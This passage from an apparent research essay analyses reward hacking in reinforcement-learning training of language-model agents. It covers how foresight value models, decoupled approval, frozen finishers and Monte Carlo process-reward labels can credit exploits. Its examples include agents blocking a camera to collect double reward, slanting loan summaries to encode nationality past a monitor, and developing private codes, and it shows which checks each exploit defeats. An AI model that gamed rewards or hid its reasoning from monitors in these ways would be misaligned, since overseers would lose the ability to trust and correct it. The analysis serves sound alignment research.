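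Suppose an honest route takes ten steps, with a penalty of 0.01 per step, so it is worth 0.9 under either reward. Suppose also that after blocking the camera, the continuation policy always gets the first box into the hole and gets the second in with probability $p$. If only one box goes in, the camera detects nothing, so the episode runs to its 50-step limit and earns 0.5 under either reward. If both go in, the episode earns at least 1.5 in observed reward and at most 0 in ideal reward. Blocking the camera is then worth at least $0.5 + p$ with observed labels and at most $0.5(1-p)$ with ideal ones.

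| Chance of the second box | Blocking, observed labels (at least) | Blocking, ideal labels (at most) | Honest route, either label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

With observed labels, blocking scores higher than the honest route whenever $p$ is above 0.4, which matches the threshold in the earlier example by coincidence. A longer honest route lowers this threshold, and a one-step route would raise it only to 0.49. With ideal labels, blocking scores lower at every $p$, and the gap widens as the agent gets better at the hack. Refitting on the same episodes therefore helps the designers if the labels are ideal and hurts them if the labels are observed.

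The observed reward has only one error, the payment for the second box, but an accurate value model trained on it wrongly approves each step that leads toward a double score. This weakens the argument that step-by-step approval limits the damage from a mistake about any one step. That may be true when an overseer's mistakes are isolated, but mistakes that come from the same error in the reward all favor the same exploit, and together they can approve a complete plan.

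Heath's approval models, which penalize a step for predicted hacking, would behave like the ideal labels. As an agent became better at the hack, a refitted model would give blocking a lower score. Heath lists approval based on simulated outcomes under the agent's own policy as an experiment still to run. Theorem C.3 already settles the result for exact values, so an experiment would be more useful for measuring how much data and how many refits an imperfect model needs before blocking the camera overtakes the honest route.

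### Monte Carlo and bootstrapped targets

The calculations so far use Monte Carlo targets, in which each label comes from the reward of a completed episode or an average over several. Developers can instead use bootstrapped targets, which add the immediate reward to the model's own current estimate for the next state. It may then take several passes over the data for the exploit's payoff to raise the estimated value of an early step. With enough data and accurate fitting, both methods approach the same average for a given continuation policy, so bootstrapping doesn't change the threshold.

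The methods differ in how noisy their estimates are. Sun and colleagues note that Monte Carlo estimates are right on average but can be far off with few samples. If a step's true success rate is $q$, the variance of an estimate from $k$ continuations is $q(1-q)/k$, which is largest when $q$ is 0.5. The labels in the example are therefore nearly at their noisiest around $p = 0.4$, where the ranking of the two actions changes. Even at $p = 0.1$, about 5% of setup labels averaged over four continuations would exceed 0.7 by chance. A model that averages over many similar steps reduces the effect of these errors, while one that memorizes individual labels might favour some setup actions too early.

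Bootstrapping reduces this variance, but Q-learning, a common bootstrapping algorithm, makes the leak easier. It builds its target from the best-scoring next action instead of the one the policy took. The setup action's target is then 1 even if the agent completes the exploit only 10% of the time, provided the data contain enough completed exploits for the algorithm to learn what the payoff step earns.

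## When a frozen policy finishes the episode

Refitting a foresight model is risky because the agent that has learned the payoff step also produces the next labels. One precaution is to have a different policy, which training never updates, finish the episodes. The agent then can't rely on its own later actions to complete an exploit, and the overseer still gets actual outcomes instead of guesses. This resembles an earlier method for agents that can interfere with their own feedback.

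### Decoupled approval

An agent ordinarily receives feedback on the action it takes. If that action corrupts the feedback, the agent never gets an accurate score for it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes drawing two actions independently from the agent's policy at each step. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor scores the other, called the query. Training uses only the query's score and, as in MONA, passes no reward back from later steps.

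Suppose honest work deserves a score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score. An ordinary agent gets 10 for tampering and 1 for work. Under decoupled approval, an agent that tampers 20% of the time adds an average of 2 points to the score for each query, whatever the query is about. Work then averages 3 and tampering 2, so training still favours work.

The proof works the same way. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the supervisor's true approval of query $k$ in state $s$, and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. The expected update to the policy $\pi$ is

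$$E[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)] = E[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)] + E[c]\;E[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)]$$

where $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ is the change to the network that makes $k$ more likely. The terms separate because the action that causes $c$ is independent of $k$. The last factor is zero, since the probabilities of all queries must add up to 1, so tampering has no effect on average.

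The method makes two large assumptions. The first is that the supervisor's approval is accurate, meaning that an agent that maximizes it at each step also maximizes the true return. The second is that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every query. Uesato and colleagues think the second assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions might raise only the scores of queries about those actions.

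The experiment tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples and its feedback is recorded as the distance between two blocks that it can push. The results below are averages over two seeds, and the return counts the true reward.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
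| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on the true reward directly | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary training came before any decoupling. The myopic agents tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for the blocks. Decoupling then removed much of this tampering.

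The supervisor in this experiment was a trained value model taken from the agent in the last row of the table, which had learned from the true rewards instead of the feedback recorded by the blocks. The experiment therefore shows a myopic agent learning well from a foresight model trained on uncorrupted labels. If the value model had learned from the corrupted rewards, it would presumably have assigned tampering a high value. That error would be part of $\delta(s,k)$ and specific to the query, so decoupling would not cancel it.

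Uesato and colleagues also note that approval should ideally reflect the value of actions under the agent's current policy, which would mean updating the approval as the agent changes. If the label reward is flawed, these updates can bring back a multi-step hack.

### Loan Applications in full

Decoupled approval separates the action the agent carries out from the action the supervisor scores. Having a frozen policy finish the episode separates the policy that chooses a step from the policy that determines its outcome. Farquhar and colleagues call the two ideas conceptually related. They tested the frozen-policy idea in their Loan Applications environment, where the agent summarizes an application and then decides from the summary alone.

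A program generates the applicants. It draws an income between $10,000 and $100,000 and sets the expenses by adding random noise to the income. It labels the application "accept" if income exceeds expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flips 30% of these labels at random. It then makes every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every other applicant English. Nationality therefore always matches the label, while cash flow matches it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent can average at most 0.4 without using nationality.

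A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash rates each summary from 0 to 10 on how much it discusses or hints at nationality, and the environment turns the rating into a penalty of up to 1. This penalty is the MONA agent's only reward for the summary, so it serves as the approval. It is a narrow form of foresight because it reflects almost nothing about what makes a summary useful.

Farquhar and colleagues ran five seeds of each method. The MONA agents scored roughly 0.4, the most they could earn without information about nationality, and the ordinary agents scored well above that. Average penalties were below 0.002 for both, so the monitor's penalties didn't show how the ordinary agents exceeded the limit.

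To test whether the agents relied on nationality, the experimenters swapped the nationality in each application and left everything else unchanged, including the decision that counted as correct. An agent's reward would fall from 1 to −1 if it relied entirely on nationality, and would stay at 0.4 if it relied entirely on cash flow. The ordinary agents' reward dropped sharply, while the MONA agents' barely changed. This is strong evidence that nationality caused the ordinary agents' decisions, and the test works even if nobody can find the nationality in the summary.

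The monitor probably didn't cause the agent to hide the information. In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, yet the ordinary agent still didn't mention it openly. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model was already reluctant to do so before this training. *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study of a 7-billion-parameter chat model, also found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to decide loans entirely by nationality or gender while rarely giving these as reasons. A developer who removed episodes that openly mentioned nationality before fitting a foresight model might therefore keep most of the hacked ones.

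### The frozen decision maker

In the key variant, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the rater's approval of each summary with the outcome of a loan decision. A frozen model read the summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the summary's approval. Training still passed no reward from the agent's own decision back to its summary, so the agent had no incentive to coordinate with its later self.

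The hack returned anyway. The agent learned to vary the sentiment of its summaries by nationality, and the frozen model's decisions followed the sentiment. The swap test again showed that nationality was causing the decisions, which the test had not shown under the rater's approval. The paper doesn't give the number of seeds for this comparison, so the result is better evidence that the hack can return than of how strongly it returns.

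A calculation shows why freezing offers so little protection here. Suppose the frozen model decides by cash flow when a summary is neutral. Slanting the summary then matters only in the 30% of cases where cash flow gives the wrong answer. If the slant corrects a share $q$ of those decisions and does no harm elsewhere, the average approval is

$$2(0.7 + 0.3q) - 1 = 0.4 + 0.6q$$

Any $q$ above zero makes slanting worthwhile. Correcting a quarter of those decisions would raise approval from 0.4 to 0.55. Slanting works as long as the frozen model responds to how the summary is written, even if the model has no information about the hack and gains nothing from it.

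A finisher that ignored tone would have a $q$ of zero, so this hack would earn nothing. The protection comes from how the finisher responds, and freezing it doesn't change that. A frozen finisher may be easier to exploit than one that learns, because its responses stay the same while the agent experiments. In another environment, which Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The agents sometimes tried signalling their price limits to each other but never settled into stable cooperation. The researchers attribute this to their learning set-up, so the contrast with the frozen model is only suggestive.

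Decoupled approval would not have prevented this either. A slanted summary raises its own score by influencing the frozen model's decision, whether or not the agent ever acts on that summary. Uesato and colleagues had to exclude this kind of corruption from their proof.

There is still a case for using simulated outcomes. Liang and colleagues (2025) propose showing human raters the simulated results of an AI's actions. This could reduce flattery, because a rater who sees that pleasant advice turned out badly is less likely to reward it. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this proposal but prefer to keep outcomes out of the approval and to address single-step hacks by giving overseers better help. Their frozen-model result supports this preference when the measured outcome is flawed, but it is much weaker evidence against showing raters outcomes they can judge for themselves.

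### Early and late hacks

If a frozen model can complete its half of the hack without any training, one might doubt that the hack by the ordinary agents really took two steps. Farquhar and colleagues examined this by giving the agents' summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash and comparing its decisions with the agents' own. They call the result the learned decision advantage:

$$\frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{agent}}}$$

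Here $R_{\text{agent}}$ is the reward when the agent decides, and $R_{\text{frozen}}$ is the reward when the frozen model decides from the same summaries. A value near zero means that an untrained model can do almost as well as the agent. A high value means that much of the reward depends on what the agent has learned about making the decision.

Early in ordinary training, the advantage was low because the agents' summaries also swayed the untrained model, so the agents needed little coordination between their two steps. The advantage then rose gradually as the agents learned a better hack. They wrote summaries that suited their own way of reading them, and the frozen model did somewhat worse with these summaries.

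Farquhar and colleagues describe the early strategy as essentially a single-step hack and compare it to what the MONA agent learned from the frozen model's decisions. Elsewhere, though, they say that the frozen model let multi-step hacking return. The two descriptions are compatible because the hack takes two steps, but the agent has to learn only the first. A slanted summary gets no reward without a decision that follows it, and an untrained model already makes that decision.

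The measure can't identify a hack by itself. The MONA agents had an advantage of about 50%, and the ordinary agents reached a similar level by the end of training. With a reward of 0.4, a 50% advantage means that the frozen model earned about 0.2 from the MONA agents' summaries, which corresponds to being right 60% of the time. Only the swap test distinguishes the MONA agents, which wrote neutral summaries and learned to make better decisions from them, from the ordinary agents, which learned to recover the nationality from theirs.

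An untrained frozen model can credit early hacks, which work on any ordinary reader, but it gives less credit to late ones, in which the summaries are written for a reader that has learned a private code. A foresight model fitted to the late agents' own episodes would lack this protection, because its labels would reflect what the trained reader could do. It could then approve summaries in the private code, and the immediate reward for its decisions could teach a new MONA agent to read them.

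### From rollouts to a fitted model

In the frozen-model experiment, the approval came directly from rollouts (sampled continuations of the episode), without a model fitted to them. But each rollout is the kind of label a foresight model learns from, and a model that fitted many of them perfectly would predict their average and give the agent the same incentives. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a foresight model's target can contain a hack, even when the agent in training never finishes the episodes that supply the labels.

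It is weaker evidence about what an imperfect model would learn. A network might miss a subtle slant, which would weaken the hack, or give credit for heavy-handed wording that would not affect a real decision. What the model learns also depends on its inputs. A model that reads only summaries could reward a marked tone, but it could not teach the agent which tone to use for which applicant. A model that also reads the original application could learn the match between tone and nationality.

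Rollouts are more dangerous than a fitted model in one respect. The frozen model responds to whatever the agent writes next, so when the agent finds a new way to influence it, the agent's approval rises immediately. With a fitted model, approval rises only if the training data covers that kind of influence or the model generalizes to it.

No published experiment appears to have fitted a value model to outcomes that include exploits and then trained a myopic language-model agent on its scores, but the necessary parts exist. *QLASS* (2025) labels each action in a language agent's tree of explored actions with its long-term value, then trains a network, starting from a fine-tuned language model, to predict these labels by minimizing squared error. *Digi-Q* (2025) does something similar for agents that operate devices. It adds a small network on top of a vision-language model to score a whole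 turn, such as typing a query into a box. Choudhury's AgentPRM adds the myopic policy update, though in a game with no reported flaw in its reward. Heath trained approval models in Camera Dropbox, but on labels that already identified the hacks.

Loan Applications would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could save the applications, summaries and decision rewards from ordinary agents, fit a foresight model to them, and train a new MONA agent on its scores. Swapping the nationalities would show whether the new agent had learned the hack. Researchers could also fit one foresight model to episodes from early in ordinary training and another to late episodes, to test whether an agent that has never used a private code can learn it from a foresight model's scores.

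## Monte Carlo step labels in process reward models

Most of the evidence on models that learn to score steps from outcomes comes from mathematics. Researchers train process reward models on written solutions, and many label each step by checking whether solutions continued from it reach the right answer. Their data contain many bad steps that led to rewarded answers. Most of these steps were not exploits, but they show what a model learns when its labels record only the final outcome.

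### Finishing the solution many times

The first process reward models learned from human labels for each step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced these labels with estimates from sampling. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a language model finish it several times, and compared each final answer with the known one. They defined a step's quality as its "potential to deduce the correct answer". The idea came from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to judge a position by playing on from it.

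If $K$ of $N$ continuations reach the right answer, the step can get either of two labels:

$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{K}{N}, \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = 1 \text{ if } K \ge 1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

A step's soft label is the share of its sampled continuations that succeed, and its hard label records whether any succeeds. Wang, Li and colleagues sampled eight continuations per step and labelled about 440,000 solutions to school and competition problems. They trained on hard labels, mainly because hard labels fit an ordinary language-model training pipeline.

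They then used the model's scores to reward each step when training a small language model, Mistral-7B. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Rewarding only whole solutions raised accuracy to 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH. Labels made from outcomes can therefore teach a model something useful about early steps.

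Sampling takes a lot of compute, since a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the amount of sampling with a binary search for the first error. They sample continuations from the midpoint of a solution with a wrong answer. If any continuation reaches the correct answer, they treat the first half as correct and search the second half. If none does, they search the first half. A 16-step solution then needs four checks instead of 16. They collected more than 1.5 million step labels this way without human annotators.

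The search assumes that if one continuation succeeds, every step before it is correct, and Luo and colleagues explicitly set false positives aside. Suppose the first of 16 steps contains the error, but 5% of continuations from any point still reach the right answer through luck or an exploit. With eight continuations, each check has a 34% chance of at least one success. The search finds the true error only if none of the four checks produces a success, which happens 19% of the time. Otherwise it places the error too late and labels at least one wrong step as correct.

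### Correct steps and rewarded steps

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, distinguishes process reward models, which judge whether the current step is correct, from value models, which estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. These can differ because a solution can go wrong after a correct step or reach the right answer despite an incorrect one. Monte Carlo labels measure the chance of reaching the right answer, so a process reward model trained on them learns to be a value model.

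A foresight model is meant to predict how useful a step will be, so this isn't a mistake in itself. It becomes a problem when the model predicts a kind of success the designers would reject.

*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a wrong step that a model can harmlessly recover from. The problem asks for the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The partial solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 times 10. A weak model continues from there and ends up with fractions. A stronger one notices that the numbers must be whole, tries other factors, and reaches the correct answer, 205. This is not a reward hack, even though the answer check rewards a continuation that began with a false step.

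The label would be the same if two errors had cancelled out, if the model had guessed an answer and checked it, or if it had copied from a leaked answer key. Copying is plainly a hack, but guessing is harder to classify because it can be a respectable way to solve a problem even though it is poor evidence that the model can derive the result. *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, a 2026 paper on shortcuts in science benchmarks, conjectures that reinforcement learning on final answers makes guess-and-verify a rational policy, because the reward is the same whether the model derived the answer or searched for it. The paper proposes a controlled training experiment to test this.

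Corrected mistakes also differ from setup actions in that they tend to make reward less likely. Suppose the continuation policy succeeds 80% of the time after a correct step and 50% of the time after a wrong one, because it often catches the error. The soft labels average 0.8 and 0.5, so an agent trained on them still learns the correct step. A setup action whose exploit succeeds 90% of the time would average 0.9 and beat both. Wrong steps that lead to right answers are therefore good evidence that outcome labels give credit to both acceptable and unacceptable routes to reward, but they don't show that an agent would learn to prefer the unacceptable ones.

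### How hard labels magnify rare exploits

Suppose a fraction $p = 0.05$ of the continuations from a step earn the reward through an exploit, and none earn it honestly. The soft label is the fraction of sampled continuations that earn the reward, so it averages 0.05 however many are sampled. The hard label is positive if any of the $N$ sampled continuations earns the reward, which happens with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. With eight continuations this is 34%, so a model that fits the hard labels well gives the step a score of about 0.34, nearly seven times its average reward.

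| Exploit's success rate | Average soft label | Average hard label, 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Drawing more samples makes soft labels more precise, but it pushes hard labels further from the average reward. With enough samples, a step gets a positive hard label whenever the exploit is possible from that step, however unlikely.

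On any single problem, hard labels still rank steps in the same order as soft ones, because the chance of a positive label rises with the success rate. The order can change when a model averages over problems it can't tell apart. Suppose an honest step always succeeds on half of the problems and never on the rest, while a setup action leads to a successful exploit 20% of the time on every problem. The soft labels average 0.5 for the honest step and 0.2 for the setup action. With eight samples, the hard labels average 0.5 and 0.83. A MONA agent trained on the hard-label scores would learn the setup action, even though that action earns less than half as much reward as the honest step.

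Two studies found signs of the same weakness in ordinary mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand and compared them with the automatic labels. When a 70-billion-parameter model finished the solutions, the hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations but less accurate with more, which the researchers attribute to false positives. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew. Even so, models trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well.

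Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied a dataset of 3.17 million steps from problems with images. A step counted as correct if any of 16 continuations succeeded, and only 3.57% of steps counted as wrong. They trained models on different quarters of the data. The quarter with the lowest success rates produced a worse model than a quarter with a similar share of wrong steps but higher success rates. They think many positive labels in the low-success quarter rested on a few lucky continuations and had the same effect as labelling wrong steps correct. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the two quarters may have differed in other ways.

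A result from Zhang and colleagues seems to conflict with this. They varied the share of continuations that had to succeed, from more than one-eighth to more than seven-eighths in steps of one-eighth. Performance fell as the threshold rose, and accepting any success worked best.

A likely reason is that their continuation policy often failed on hard problems even after a correct step, so one success in eight was sometimes the only sign that the step was right. The best rule depends on what usually causes rare successes. Counting them makes sense if the cause is a weak solver, but it gives an exploit as much credit as possible if the exploit is the cause. Developers who copy hard labels from mathematics to tasks with a hackable reward would be using the labelling rule that most favours rare exploits.

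### The Qwen comparison

The Qwen team also compared three sources of labels. They labelled 860,000 solutions by Monte Carlo sampling, had a large language model judge the steps of the same solutions, and took a smaller set of human labels from the existing PRM800K dataset. They trained a process reward model on each set of labels and tested each model in two ways.

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones. In the best-of-8 test, the model scores eight solutions to each problem, and the result is the share of problems for which the top-scoring solution has the right final answer.

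| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench, average F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo sampling | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two tests give opposite rankings. The best-of-8 results span only one percentage point, and all three are below the 66.2% from taking the most common answer, so their order means little by itself. But a good explanation for the order is that best-of-8 counts a flawed solution with a right answer as a success, so a model isn't penalized for tolerating such solutions. The researchers checked a sample of right-answer solutions by hand and found errors in many of them, especially on harder problems.

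They then tested several models on 521 ProcessBench solutions that reached the right answer but contained a wrong step. Averaged over four problem sets, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 3.8% of cases, while the same base model trained on human labels located it in 38.2%. One set had only seven cases, but the model trained on human labels did far better on all four. The two models' training solutions also came from different sources, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

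A model trained on outcomes gave high scores to steps that came before a reward, including steps a person would have rejected. This is the closest result in mathematics to inherited exploit value.

The F1 scores are a poorer measure of this because they also fall when a model rejects correct solutions. On Omni-MATH, the hardest problem set, the Monte Carlo model accepted only 54.4% of fully correct solutions, while the judge-trained model accepted 95.4%. A continuation policy that often fails after correct steps would produce such false alarms, which are unrelated to exploits.

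Another of Zhang and colleagues' results supports the view that Monte Carlo labels produce value models. To rank whole solutions, developers must reduce the step scores to a single score. Multiplying the scores or taking the lowest worked better than using the last score for models trained on human or judge labels, but the last score alone worked best for models trained on Monte Carlo labels. This would be expected if each Monte Carlo model score already predicts the final outcome, since the last prediction is based on the most information.

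*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, a 2026 paper, argues that developers should judge these models by their effect on the policies trained with them. The same test would suit a foresight model, provided that developers measure the trained policy with something other than the label reward. Otherwise a policy that learned an exploit would count as an improvement, much as flawed solutions with right answers count as successes in best-of-8.

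To clean up the Monte Carlo labels, the Qwen team kept a solution only if the sampling and the language-model judge located its first error at the same step. This consensus filtering left about 40% of the data. On ProcessBench, the model trained on the filtered data did much better than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels. The team's released 7-billion-parameter model, also trained on consensus-filtered data, located the error in 53.9% of the solutions that contained an error but reached the right answer.

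Consensus filtering can remove systematic exploits as well as random error, because the judge has evidence that the answer check lacks. But it removes an exploit only if the judge flags it. With the trivial tests from Test-driven Development, a judge that checked only correctness would find no error and sampling would show that the tests led to reward, so the filter would keep the example. Catching this exploit would require a judge that evaluates whether the tests could expose a bad program.

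### Implicit process rewards

Some methods get step scores without sampling any continuations. The simplest gives every step the label of the whole solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes FreePRM, which derives its step labels from whether the final answer was correct. If the answer came from an exploit, the setup action gets credit along with every other step.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, found a subtler way. They train a language model $\pi_\theta$ to predict whether whole solutions are correct, but they write its prediction as a comparison with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

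$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $y$ is the solution and $\beta$ is a constant. The logarithm of a text's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the same formula also gives a score for each step. Yuan and colleagues call these scores implicit process rewards. They prove that the total up to step $t$ is

$$q_t = \beta \log E\big[\,e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le t}\,\big]$$

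where $E$ averages over the ways the reference model might finish the solution from there. This total is never below the average reward of those continuations and never above the best one. It approaches the average, like a soft label, when $\beta$ is large, and the maximum, like a hard label, when $\beta$ is close to zero. Yuan and colleagues see the middle position as an advantage, because soft labels undervalue steps on problems the solver finds hard, and hard labels overvalue steps.

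Because $q_t$ lies between the average and the maximum reward, it can overvalue steps that lead to an exploit. They used $\beta = 0.05$. Suppose the learned reward is 1 for continuations that complete an exploit and 0 for the rest, and 5% complete it. The average is 0.05, but $q_t$ is about 0.85. An honest step that earns 1 in 70% of continuations would get 0.98, so a fourteenfold difference in success rate almost disappears. With $\beta = 1$, the exploit's value would be only 0.08. Real learned rewards don't run from exactly 0 to 1, and the size of the distortion depends on how large $\beta$ is compared with their spread, but the error always gives rare successes too much weight.

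A step's reward is the change it causes in $q_t$. If an exploit becomes likely only after a setup action, that action gets a large positive reward, even though no one labelled it.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses these scores in a training loop called PRIME. In each round, the agent writes several solutions to each problem and a checker grades them. The loop keeps the problems with both right and wrong answers, updates the implicit reward model on the graded solutions, then updates the agent. Compared with training on outcomes alone, PRIME was 2.5 times as sample-efficient and improved performance on hard mathematics problems by 6.9%.

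Cui and colleagues say that these constant updates fundamentally reduce reward hacking, by which they mean an agent exploiting an outdated model's errors. But constant updating is also the fastest form of refitting, so a newly rewarded exploit affects the step scores within a round. There may be little to exploit in mathematics, where answers are checked exactly, but PRIME also trains on programming, where the reward is the share of test cases passed and a program can pass tests without solving the problem.

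PRIME isn't myopic, because its updates add up the rewards of later steps and include the final outcome. The reward from a hack could therefore reinforce early steps even if the step scores didn't favor them, so PRIME's results provide little evidence of how those scores would behave under MONA.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to agents that act over several turns. Training compares two episodes of the same task and adjusts the step scores so that the better episode has the higher total. If an episode wins the comparison through an exploit, the adjustment favours all the actions that distinguish it from the other episode, including the setup. Over many comparisons, actions that appear equally often in winning and losing episodes should gain little, while a setup action that appears mostly in winning ones keeps its credit.

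### What denoising removes

Better statistics reduce the random error in a Monte Carlo label, but removing the value it inherits from reward exploits requires evidence beyond the reward used to compute the label. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and reward exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

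Some repairs are purely statistical. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats three successes in eight as a count from a small sample, instead of training the model to output exactly 0.375. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) sample more continuations, up to 32, for steps whose success rate is uncertain. Both methods estimate the average reward well, but an exploit that succeeds every time leaves no uncertainty to resolve, so both would give its setup action a high score with high confidence.

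Ma and colleagues also group continuations by length and by how confident the model was when writing them. Exploits might well be concentrated in one group, such as short and confident continuations, which a person could inspect. The method doesn't look for exploits, and it averages the groups back together.

Li and colleagues select training solutions that contain both right and wrong steps and whose positive steps have high success rates. A model trained on a tenth of the data, chosen this way, performed as well as one trained on the full set. This selection would tend to drop exploits that rarely work and keep those that nearly always do, because their high success rates make the solutions containing them look more reliable.

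*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) corrects Monte Carlo labels without an outside judge. It divides the success rates of steps shortly before an apparent error by the labeling model's "self-confidence", which is how often that model solves the problem from the beginning. This makes labels from weak and strong models more comparable. Together with the paper's other changes, the correction raised the ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1, with labels from a model of only 1.5 billion parameters.

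On problems with high self-confidence, Ding and colleagues also mark every step of a solution as correct if its final answer is right, without checking the steps, because they had found that such solutions contain few errors. This saves a lot of computation when the model solves the mathematics honestly. But a model that can exploit a problem 90% of the time also has a self-confidence of 0.9 on it. Its exploits would enter the training data with every step marked as correct, so a method that works well against random error would make a systematic exploit worse.

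Filtering by agreement between two models has a similar limit. Wang, Liu and colleagues label each step twice, once with a weak model finishing the solutions and once with a strong one, and keep only the steps on which the labels agree. In a test on 50 problems, the labels were 78.2% accurate with the weak model, 83.4% with the strong one and 94.1% after filtering. Besides reducing sampling error, the filter removes mistaken steps from which only the strong model can recover. It would also remove an exploit that only the strong model can complete, but it would keep one that both models can complete.

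If both models can complete the exploit, the filter may help or hurt. Suppose each model completes it in 5% of continuations and each hard label uses eight independent samples. Keeping only the steps on which the models agree then lowers the share of positive labels from 34% to 20%. If each model completes the exploit 30% of the time, filtering raises that share from 94% to more than 99%. Filtering starts to hurt at a success rate of about 8%. In the Loan Applications experiment, even an untrained model responded to slanted summaries, so there is little reason to expect a weak model to disagree about an exploit that is easy to finish.

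Another repair changes how training uses the scores. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method called PURE, which finds the lowest step score in a solution, assigns it to every step up to the one that received it, and gives later steps no credit. An agent then can't make up for a bad step by adding many high-scoring ones. But PURE doesn't discourage a hack in which every step reliably leads to reward, because none of the steps scores low. It also passes a later step's score to earlier steps, which MONA forbids.

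In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closest to removing a systematic error at its source. They use a language model to judge whether each successful continuation succeeded by correcting the step in question. If it did, they count it as a failure for that step. This raised the average ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3. They then retrain the reward model several times, replacing a label with the model's score whenever the two differ by more than a set threshold. This brought the average to 57.4.

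The retraining again favours the more common label. Suppose the model cannot tell a group of setup actions apart, and 90% of them have a label of 1 because the exploit is common. The model scores them all at about 0.9. That is far from the labels of the remaining 10%, so the retraining replaces those zeros with 0.9, which raises the group's average label to 0.99. If the exploit were rare and only 10% had a label of 1, the same procedure would lower the average from 0.1 to 0.01.

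The judge's question about corrections would miss most exploits, because an exploit relies on its setup action rather than correcting it. The question may also be wrong for a foresight model, since an agent's ability to recover from a mistake is a legitimate part of a step's value. The same procedure could instead have the judge look for continuations that earned their reward in a way the designers would reject, and count those as failures before averaging the results. That would remove the exploit's reward from the label of every step before it, provided the judge recognised the exploit. Even with the simpler question about corrections, the labels that Xie and colleagues obtained agreed with human annotators on only 67% to 71% of steps.

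## Exploits that the training data never contained

A developer could keep the foresight model from learning to value exploits in its data by training it only on episodes without them. The model would still have to score steps unlike any in its data, and it might give a high score to a setup action for an exploit that no earlier agent had taken.

Better labels don't help when the training data contains no exploits. If the flawed reward and the ideal one disagree only about episodes that contain an exploit, they produce identical labels on exploit-free data, and so the same trained model. In Camera Dropbox, ideal labels gave blocking the camera a low value because the training episodes included blocked cameras. Without those episodes, the score for blocking would depend entirely on how the model generalizes.

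### Why an unfamiliar step might score highly

A model can give a setup action a high score because similar steps led to rewarded exploits in the training data (inheritance). It can also do so because a new exploit shares a feature with honest successes, such as few failing tests or a confident summary. Or the score can be a mistake, and the step doesn't lead to reward at all.

When a foresight model predicts a high reward for an exploit absent from its training data, it may be correctly extending a learned pattern or making an error. The two cases can't be distinguished from within the model, because both are predictions about unfamiliar steps. The difference is whether the exploit actually earns the reward used as the training label. If it does, the prediction is accurate, even though the designers would reject the behaviour.

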